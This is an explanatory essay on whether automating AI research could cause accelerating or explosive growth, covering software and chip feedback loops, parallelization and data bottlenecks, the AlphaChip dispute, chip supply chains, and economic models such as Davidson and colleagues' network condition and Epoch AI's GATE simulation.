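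Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much they would hold research back. Such data would be useful well beyond AI. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.)

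### Growth spurts

The gains from improving one part of an AI system are similarly limited by the other parts. Suppose half the compute for training a model goes into generating practice answers and half into adjusting the model. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if generating practice answers took no compute, overall efficiency would only double.

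Cunningham and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain one kind of growth spurt. When the compute costs of two necessary processes add up, overall software efficiency is

1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂

If AI improves only S₂, the feedback loop weakens as S₂ rises. In the example, a 1% improvement in S₂ raises S by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold gain. Progress might accelerate for a while, then stall until AI could also improve the other process. The acceleration can also end because a process is close to its natural limit, like the kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency.

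Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, for example in making trained models run faster. Finding better architectures is harder because a convincing test may need a large training run. Spurts in different parts of the system could still add up to fast progress if AI learned to improve each part before the gains from the previous one ran out.

### Picking the low apples

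Even within one part of the system, AI may find only the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them eventually, while AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work faster but can reach only the lower branches. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

share of apples left = q × e^(−x − y) + (1 − q) × e^(−x)

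Here q is the share of the apples that the agents can reach, x is the amount of human searching, and y is the amount of agent searching. More agent searching reduces the first term but not the second.

Suppose people pick 10% of the remaining apples each month, and new agents can reach 40% of what is left. The agents pick their share almost at once, which equals about five months of human progress. People then go back to picking 10% of the remainder each month. Running a second copy of the agent adds nothing, because the first has already picked everything within reach. Each new generation of models therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate. In practice the jumps would blur together, because companies release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

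Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from a public contest to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, an optimiser people invented during the contest, reduced the time by 21%, while two AI-assisted contributions reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Muon came in October 2024, when there was much more time left to save.

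In another test, Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve his training code for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were mostly small adjustments to settings.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could reach about a week of professional work, and in another around a month, so their estimate is very loose. Newer agents have also replaced the ones it describes, and in this model newer agents reach further.

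Agents could still set off a self-sustaining acceleration if the improvements they found enabled the next generation to find even more. Progress would accelerate if each gain in agents' ability led to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, and fade if the next gain were only 0.8 times as large. The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond agents' current ability, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept. It also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery, such as a new architecture, creates a new supply of easy improvements for agents.

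### More researchers than research can use

Even if AI could do every research task, it might not be possible to put all the AI researchers to work at once. Jones's equation doesn't include this limit. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

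Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up their work and combine the results. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If P is the amount of research effort that this technology can absorb, then

effective research effort = min(E, P)

The table shows how this could change the earlier example in which λ is 1, β is 2/3 and the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. It assumes that P starts no higher than E.

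| Growth of P per doubling of software | Time for ten doublings of software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 20 months | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| 74% | 31 months | Slower explosion |
| 59% | 45 months | Steady exponential growth |

The value of r is 1.5 in every row, so someone who looked only at r would predict an explosion in each. Trammell thinks the number of researchers usually limited progress more than the ability to coordinate them, so past growth rates can't show which row is right. In his model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

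AI research has at least two limits of this kind. Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before it, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make any one run finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do next.

Coordination should be easier for AI than for people, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and experimental records without training. Trammell accepts that automation could bring a large one-time jump in P. A larger jump would delay the limit. If the jump left P ten times as high as E, and P then grew by 59% per doubling of software, the first ten doublings would still take only 20 months, and the limit would take effect only after this thousandfold improvement.

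Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually train AI researchers whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do, and more intelligent researchers could speed up progress even if their number didn't grow. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but that forecasts of its timing leave out an important quantity.

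To measure that quantity, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what group size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. A short time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

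The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he expects losses at every stage to prevent a fast takeoff. For example, a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to have the same problem, partly because similar models propose similar solutions.

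He also argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text better isn't always more useful to customers. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, software that automatically searched for better model designs caused great excitement, but it never changed his job. People will also keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he thinks this will cause only minor delays.

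Lambert bases these points on experience and gives no measurements. The human limit of a few dozen agents is also weak evidence about AI managers, which could follow far more projects at once. His argument about similar solutions is stronger, since better management alone would not fix that problem. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", but this depends on the scale used to measure it. For instance, a linear rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

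### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and this may be the most important delay that extra AI researchers can't remove directly. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, so the methods used to train a model would be badly out of date by the time training finished.

Developers could respond by shortening the runs. If software became four times as efficient, they could train a model of the same capability on the same chips in about three weeks instead of three months. Or they could keep the run at three months and use four times as much effective compute, or split the gain and use twice as much in six weeks. Shorter runs would reduce the delay, but they would leave less of the efficiency gain for making the model more capable.

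Post-training could also keep improving a finished model, and it brought large gains in the first reasoning models. Some improvements need no training, such as software that runs the same model with less computing power, which would immediately allow more automated researchers to run at once.

Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much the time needed to train models would slow an explosion. The earlier example with a new model every three months suggests that a fixed training time would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

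### Data and feedback

AI companies have relied heavily on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also be unable to write useful examples for AI systems that are better than they are.

More efficient learning would reduce the need for new data. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most algorithmic progress to methods that get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. If Millidge is right that most of the progress came from better data, the risk is greater. Even then, Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help produce a growing supply of post-training material.

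In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts at problems. A computer can run a program or check a proof within seconds, so developers can reward successful attempts without asking an expert. Much AI research can use the same method, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves, although a reliable answer may require a lot of experimental compute. In biology, by contrast, testing an idea for a drug may take months of laboratory work and still give an ambiguous result.

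The software loop might speed up while AI improves much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The loop can continue if only the narrow capabilities improve. If scarce real-world data meant that each software gain added less and less to the broad capabilities, AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms without a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing.

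But a narrow acceleration could also overcome the shortage of training data that kept it narrow. An AI system that was very good at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while it works. It might then learn as much from a few months of laboratory results as a present-day model would from years of them, though it would still have to wait for the experiments to run.

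## How strong are the loops that run through chips?

Even if the software loop faded out, AI could still speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of computing power. It could help design better chips (the chip technology loop) or make more of them (the chip production loop). So far, growth has come mostly from buying more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Performance per dollar, H, doubles only about every two and a half years, or grows about 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Spending on chips must therefore have grown almost 1.9-fold a year to account for the rest.

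### What AI already does in chip design

To design a chip, engineers choose an architecture, turn a description of what the chip should do into circuits, lay the circuits out and connect them with wires. Google's AlphaChip works on the layout by deciding where to put large blocks such as memory, which affects the chip's speed, size and power use. Placing these blocks used to take people weeks or months. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) claimed that the method could match or beat human designers in under six hours.

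AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game, starting with an empty grid and placing one block at a time. A conventional program then positions the smaller components. A formula scores the result for wire length, density and congestion, and AlphaChip uses the score to improve through reinforcement learning. It trains on blocks from earlier chips before it lays out a new one.

Google uses AlphaChip to help lay out its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which run its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that it placed 10 blocks on the TPU v5e, using 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks on a later TPU, Trillium, using 6.2% less. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own products and other researchers have applied it to further design steps, such as turning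 a chip's description into circuits.

Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human designers and with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. In the first tests, both the human designers and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip.

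Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that these tests had left out the practice stage, which is AlphaChip's main advantage. They also said the critics had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested older kinds of chip. They described a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it again and upheld it in 2024.

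Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, more computing power, longer training and more modern chip designs. They ran nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of them, though AlphaChip did better on timing in most. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial program produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial program less than three.

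These tests are good evidence that AlphaChip isn't generally better than existing tools. They don't show whether it improves Google's own chips, because Google hasn't published most of those designs. As Goldie and colleagues point out, Google would have little reason to use inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research paper.

Even if Google's figures are right, they imply only a weak feedback loop. Using 6% less wire in some blocks doesn't give 6% more computing per dollar, and layout is only one step in making a chip. AlphaChip is also a specialised program. It helps design the TPUs that train Gemini, but a better Gemini doesn't make AlphaChip better unless researchers use Gemini to improve it. A strong chip technology loop would require general AI systems that can do the work of chip engineers, including research on manufacturing.

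AI can also write better kernels, but these get more useful work out of existing hardware, so they belong to the software loop.

### Why better chips would be a strong but slow feedback loop

Chip research has had much higher returns than most estimates suggest for AI software research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from an r of about 5 for computing per dollar, the same value that Bloom and colleagues' results imply for chip density.

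With such a high r, progress could accelerate even if AI did only part of the research. Suppose the inputs to chip research can partly replace one another (σ = 1) and only AI labour grows, in proportion to the quality of chips. Progress then accelerates if r multiplied by AI labour's weight in research is above 1. That weight has to be more than 20% if r is 5, and more than about 67% if r is 1.5, which is on the high side for software on a fixed stock of chips.

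However, if σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough, just as with experimental compute in software research. Chip researchers need laboratories, expensive machines and trial production runs, and more AI labour does not immediately supply any of these. Nobody has estimated σ for chip research the way Whitfill and Wu did for AI companies, which leaves a large gap in the case for a strong loop.

The feedback is also slow. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that they need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If a new design doubles the speed of each chip, the world's total computing power triples over that year. It would have doubled with the old design, so the new design gives the world only 50% more computing power than the old one would have. An AI company could benefit sooner by putting its first new chips into training.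 But old chips stay useful for years. Since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI.

Physical limits also leave less room for improvement in chips than in software. Forethought estimates that chips of the current kind could become about 100 times better, and that the total possible gain is about a millionfold if technology approaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase information. At the current rate of one doubling every two and a half years, a 100-fold gain would take about 17 years. If AI made progress ten times as fast, it would take 20 months, and further gains would depend on inventing a different kind of chip.

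Chips have become faster partly by storing each number in fewer bits, but there is little or no room to go further. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The change from 32 to 4 made chips about eight times faster. An r estimated from years that included these gains is probably too high for the future.

### What limits the number of chips?

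AI computing capacity is still growing very fast, but more slowly than it did a few years ago. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an earlier Epoch AI estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes the surge of 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI now finds that new capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024. The record size for a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the biggest site holds a growing share of the total.

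Keeping up this growth requires several industries to expand together:

| Step | Main suppliers | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML only | Both logic and memory makers depend on them |
| Logic, the part of the chip that calculates | TSMC | Four AI chip designers used about 11% of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost sold out, with the shortage expected to last through 2027 |
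| Advanced packaging, which joins logic to memory | TSMC | Very scarce in early 2025, less so since TSMC expanded |
| Data centres and electricity | Builders and power companies | Tens of gigawatts in use by late 2025 |

The main bottleneck in this chain moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. Logic has been less of a problem because AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for existing factory capacity. They can't do this for high-bandwidth memory because AI already uses almost all of it.

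A dollar's worth of AI chips still draws about as much power as before, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate. Nvidia's B200 chip, from 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020. If spending kept growing 1.9-fold a year, AI would need ten times as much electricity in about three and a half years. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Better chip designers, human or AI, can't get a data centre connected to the grid sooner or persuade a town to accept one.

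AI could speed up some steps without robots. It could adjust processes in existing factories to produce more chips, or plan construction so that builders waste less time. Other steps are physical, such as installing a 165-ton ASML machine in a clean room. Forethought points out that robots would bring quicker results by taking over the final assembly of chip factories first. The whole sequence of machines that make other machines would take much longer to automate.

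### How fast could physical production double?

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages in the automation of physical work. In the first, AI directs human workers, which *The industrial explosion* estimates could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, organisations would be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers would double as people moved from other jobs.

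In the second stage, robots build more robots and factories. The world's robots most recently took six years to double in number. Forethought tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, would double in about a year. In the third stage, very small machines could build almost anything, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

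AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how much existing industry it takes to build more. If machines and factories worth $100 billion could produce another $100 billion worth within a year, without human workers, the stock would double in a year.

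Forethought cites the fruit fly as evidence for doubling times of days. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, which become adults in about a week, so a population can double its number of brains in days. Forethought concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that general-purpose chips may take longer to make. A comment on *The industrial explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory would take longer to double because of the energy required. The one-year estimate seems much more credible than days or weeks because it doesn't need a new kind of manufacturing, but it does need robots that can do nearly all physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 16 million a year five years later.

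Physical output that doubled every year would still grow more slowly than AI computing capacity does now. Capacity can grow this fast because AI companies have been taking a larger share of the chip industry's output and because chips improve each year. Once AI companies had taken as large a share as they could, growth in the number of AI chips would depend on how fast the industry expanded. Automating chip production might therefore do more at first to keep growth from slowing than to speed it up.

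### Forethought's three probabilities

Forethought asks whether each feedback loop could keep accelerating AI progress by itself once AI had taken over the work involved.

| Loop | Forethought's view of r | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

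The software estimate relies on the evidence about algorithmic efficiency and the corrections for scarce compute. For chip technology, Forethought multiplies the historical r of 5 by 60%, the share of chip research it assumes is human thinking, to get 3. It then roughly doubles this to 6, because better chips let developers train more intelligent AI researchers as well as run more of them. It lowers the result to about 4 because ideas will get harder to find, and further still because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its limits.

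Most of these adjustments are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the most generous one, the doubling for more intelligent researchers. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 instead of 4, before the last reduction for physical limits. The multiplication by 60% is more questionable, because it assumes σ is 1. If physical experiments are hard to replace, progress could stop accelerating even if the estimate of r is high.

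The basic argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This gives an r of exactly 1, so growth would be steady. For growth to accelerate, the robots must also improve their own technology enough to offset any difficulty in getting raw materials. Forethought thinks they would, because innovation has more than offset scarce materials in the past. That is plausible, but the 80% figure is less impressive than it seems, because even an r of 1.05 would count as acceleration, and that is hard to distinguish from steady growth.

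Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and says its probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Those obstacles would probably reduce the probability for chip production the most, since factories, mines and power stations need land and permits, while software research can continue in existing data centres.

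## What happens when the loops are joined to each other and to the economy?

A better AI model can help design chips, those chips can run more AI software researchers, and an economy with more AI workers can afford more chips. Forethought's three probabilities are for each feedback loop running alone, so they leave out these connections. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts all of the connections into one model and works out when growth becomes explosive.

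They use "explosive" to mean that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Other authors use the word for growth in world output of 30% a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. At that rate the world economy would double every two to three years. Growth that rose slowly from 2.0% to 2.1% to 2.2% would meet only the first definition, while steady growth of 30% would meet only the second.

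### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Suppose spending on chips stays constant and AI does 70% of the tasks in software research and 10% in hardware research. The amount of AI labour depends on software quality times hardware quality, S × H. As in earlier examples, λ is 1, β is 1 for software and β is 0.2 for hardware.

If AI labour grows by 1%, software research effort grows by 0.7%, which is enough to improve software by 0.7% at a steady pace. Hardware research effort grows by only 0.1%, but because β is so low, this is enough to improve hardware by 0.5%. AI labour therefore grows by a further 1.2%, which is more than the initial 1%. Software alone would have added 0.7% and hardware alone 0.5%, so either loop would have faded out by itself. The arithmetic is the same as for Burtsev's two companies that learn from each other.

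In a larger network, the bookkeeping requires a matrix, which is a table of how strongly each technology speeds up progress in every other. For this example it is:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Speed of hardware progress | +0.1% | +0.9% |

A 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up that technology's own progress by less than 1%, so neither can accelerate alone. But if software improves by 1% and hardware by 0.55%, software progress becomes 1.08% faster and hardware progress 0.59% faster. Each speeds up by 1.08 times its own improvement, and this factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the general result that acceleration sustains itself when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

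### A condition for the whole economy

The full model adds two more ways for AI labour to increase its own supply. AI can produce ordinary goods and services, and it can do research on general technology, A, which covers everything from farming methods to medicines. Both raise output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in chips. The amount of AI labour is then S × H × the money invested in chips, and growth is explosive if

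f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, and f_S, f_H and f_A in the three kinds of research. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1−α. Each term is the percentage by which an initial 1% increase in AI labour eventually raises AI labour through one channel.

The software and hardware terms work as in the two-sector example. In the general technology term, 1% more AI labour improves A by f_A/β_A per cent, and output rises by the same percentage. Part of the extra output goes into more machines and chips, which raise output again, and so on. If capital's share of income is 0.4, these rounds of investment multiply the original gain by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. The production term has no β, because AI workers who make goods don't have to find new ideas.

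With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Combined weight | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General technology research only | 0.54 | Out of reach, even at 100% |
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
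| Everywhere equally | 7.54 | 13% |

General technology is the weakest loop because ideas across the economy have quickly become harder to find. Automating all research on general technology would return only about half of the initial increase. Hardware matters most because chips have improved so much for each extra researcher. The low threshold for the whole economy therefore depends heavily on the historical estimate of β_H. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise from 13% to 28%. A β_H of 0.2 also can't last forever, since chips of the current kind may have only about a hundredfold improvement left.

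Below the threshold, automation still raises growth, and each extra step raises it by more than the last. If the terms add up to 0.5, a 1% gain from outside the loops leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. At 0.9 the total is 10%, and at 1 it has no limit. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for a general audience, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

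These shares are surprisingly small. Davidson's 2023 report defined takeoff as starting when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. If AI did 20% of tasks in every sector, including research, growth would pass the new threshold before takeoff began by that definition. But crossing the threshold might not look dramatic. Davidson and colleagues point out that output could take many decades to diverge if the loops were only just strong enough.

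Their result also changes how economists can answer Good's claim about ultraintelligent machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones re-examined that claim with one equation, in which a single parameter determines whether growth fades out or explodes. The network condition splits that parameter into quantities that economists could measure separately, such as the share of chip research that AI does.

### A singularity in six years?

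In the paper's simulation, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. According to their article, the stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

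Growth explodes in this case because the total in the condition is 1.33, well above the threshold. Full automation of software research contributes 1, which alone would give steady growth. Automating only 5% of tasks outside software adds another 0.33, about three quarters of it through hardware research.

The result would change if software ideas got harder to find somewhat faster. At β_S = 1.5, software would contribute 0.67 and the total would be 0.99, just too low for an explosion. That corresponds to an r of 0.67, within Tadepalli's range of 0.45 to 2.52 for language models. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r, 1.89, software would exceed the threshold on its own. The six-year figure therefore illustrates what the model can produce with moderate assumptions, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. Davidson and colleagues call it a "back-of-the-envelope calibration" and say that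 it leaves out bottlenecks.

### The weak-link objection

The simplest version of the model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1. This means that a task AI does very cheaply keeps its importance, however much of it the economy already has. In an economy where labour is the only input and AI does 13% of the tasks, output would rise about ninefold if AI labour grew to a million times the human workforce. If σ were 0.5, output would rise by at most 32%, even with unlimited AI labour and with people moving to the tasks that AI couldn't do.

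Economists call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in a 2026 working paper that weak links would restrain a growth explosion. As AI labour became abundant, each automated sector's contribution to the condition for explosive growth would shrink towards zero, even if AI still did the same share of tasks.

Farming is the standard historical example. Benjamin Jones, in a review quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, describes an Illinois farmer who set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Corn became much cheaper, but agriculture shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Jones makes the same point about computing, where Moore's law brought far larger gains. This is good evidence against an economy-wide σ of 1, under which farming would have kept its share of spending.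 The farming example somewhat overstates the problem, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if harvesting doesn't improve.

Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links are important, but reply that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for the weakening of the loop. In the calculation with σ = 0.5, the limit on output with unlimited AI labour is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks left to people. If that share halved every ten years, the limit would quadruple every ten years, which is growth of about 15% a year. If it halved every five years, growth would be about 32% a year. Both rates would be extraordinary but steady. For the growth rate to keep rising, the remaining tasks would have to disappear faster and faster, or other technology would have to speed up as well.

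The argument depends on whether AI takes over the last tasks quickly. If AI's share of tasks stayed at 13% for decades, the economy would probably not grow explosively. Today's share is less informative than how fast it is growing and whether some tasks will stay with people for a long time, because of their nature or because the law requires it.

A more general reply to people who find a bottleneck missing from the models is that it must have been slowing growth all along, so removing it could bring gains that the models also miss. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours made this argument, using the example of the slow exchange of information between human brains, which AI researchers might avoid. The argument works for bottlenecks that AI can relieve, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will relieve most of them.

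In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The newer model supports the plausibility of explosive growth under an explicit condition. It gives little reason for more confidence, because the strength of the bottlenecks is still unknown.

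### GATE, a simulation with investors in it

Davidson and colleagues mainly ask whether growth would accelerate. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how an economy might get there year by year, and lets anyone change the assumptions on a website. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three modules, which form a loop:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips, factories, and software and hardware research into effective compute.
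- The automation module uses the compute for training and for running models to calculate which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them.
- The macroeconomic module combines AI, people and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

GATE includes several constraints. Adding chips or other capital quickly costs more than adding them slowly, hardware efficiency has a ceiling, and energy and the heat from computing can limit growth. Users can make tasks hard to substitute for one another, or add a fixed input such as land. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

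GATE is more cautious than the network model in one respect, because it has no productivity growth outside AI. If an AI system discovered a better battery, the discovery itself would not raise growth in GATE. GATE also leaves out data as a separate input and assumes that software gains are equally useful at every scale, an assumption that conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' results.

With its default settings, however, GATE predicts economic growth of 23% a year in 2027, which Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The prediction is probably so high largely because a single benevolent planner makes the investment decisions in GATE. This planner maximises the value of present and future consumption and knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring, so it would start building early and on a huge scale.

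Epoch AI offers three additions that reduce the predicted growth. One makes it harder for workers to move between tasks. Another assumes that developers do less research because they can't capture its full value, for instance because rivals copy a new training method. The third makes investors uncertain about what more compute will achieve, so they invest less until they see results. The third is the most relevant today, because funding for AI depends on what investors expect.

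### Who is paying for the compute?

Cunningham and colleagues show that, within a single company, the economic loop adds to the software loop in two ways. Revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, which directly make models more capable. It also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability is measured so that it rises by 1% with each 1% increase in effective compute. Each 1% increase in capability makes software research 0.4% faster and raises revenue by 0.4%, each 1% increase in research compute makes software progress 0.8% faster, and β_S is 1. The software loop then has a strength of 0.4. Revenue growth also pays for larger training runs, which add 0.4, and for more research compute, which adds 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The total is 1.12, which is above 1, so progress accelerates, although the software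 loop alone would have faded. Growing revenue could in this way relieve the shortage of experimental compute that might otherwise stop the software loop.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues. 80,000 Hours reports four- to fivefold growth. Neither figure measures how much revenue an improvement in capability brings, because companies were also finding new customers for their existing models.

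Spending on AI is much larger than revenue from it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. These companies supply much of the computing that AI developers rent. Wachter and Wachter think the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match their spending.

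Cunningham and colleagues say that AI developers fund most of their budgets with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. They don't give an exact share, and they ask for data on how the cost of raising money changes when models improve. Without that data, we can't say how strong this part of the loop is.

Funding based on expected revenue speeds up the loop, because a company can buy chips before it has earned the money for them, but it also makes the loop easier to break. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue can raise enough to spend as much as investors expect it to bring in next year. If they expect revenue to triple, it can spend $30 billion. If they lower their forecast to 50% growth after a disappointing model, its budget drops to $15 billion, even though sales haven't fallen.

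Wachter and Wachter ask what the companies must believe for their spending to be rational. In their model, an industry occasionally has a large productivity boom, and they calculate how large the boom must be to justify the investment projected up to 2027. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by about 170%, according to the summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. By 2030, GDP would be 5 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario and 58 points higher in the most extreme one, which depends on further booms. Windfall Trust considers the moderate scenario the most useful, but notes that even it requires strong assumptions about market power, the probability of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly.

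This method can show what managers expect, but not whether they are right. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the late 1990s, but there was not yet enough demand for the optical fibre they paid for.

There is little sign so far that AI is raising output enough to pay for itself through the wider economy. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that AI-related investment made American GDP 0.2–0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than if that spending had followed its earlier trend. But this is the effect of building data centres, which would add to GDP even if the AI inside them were useless. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next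 three.

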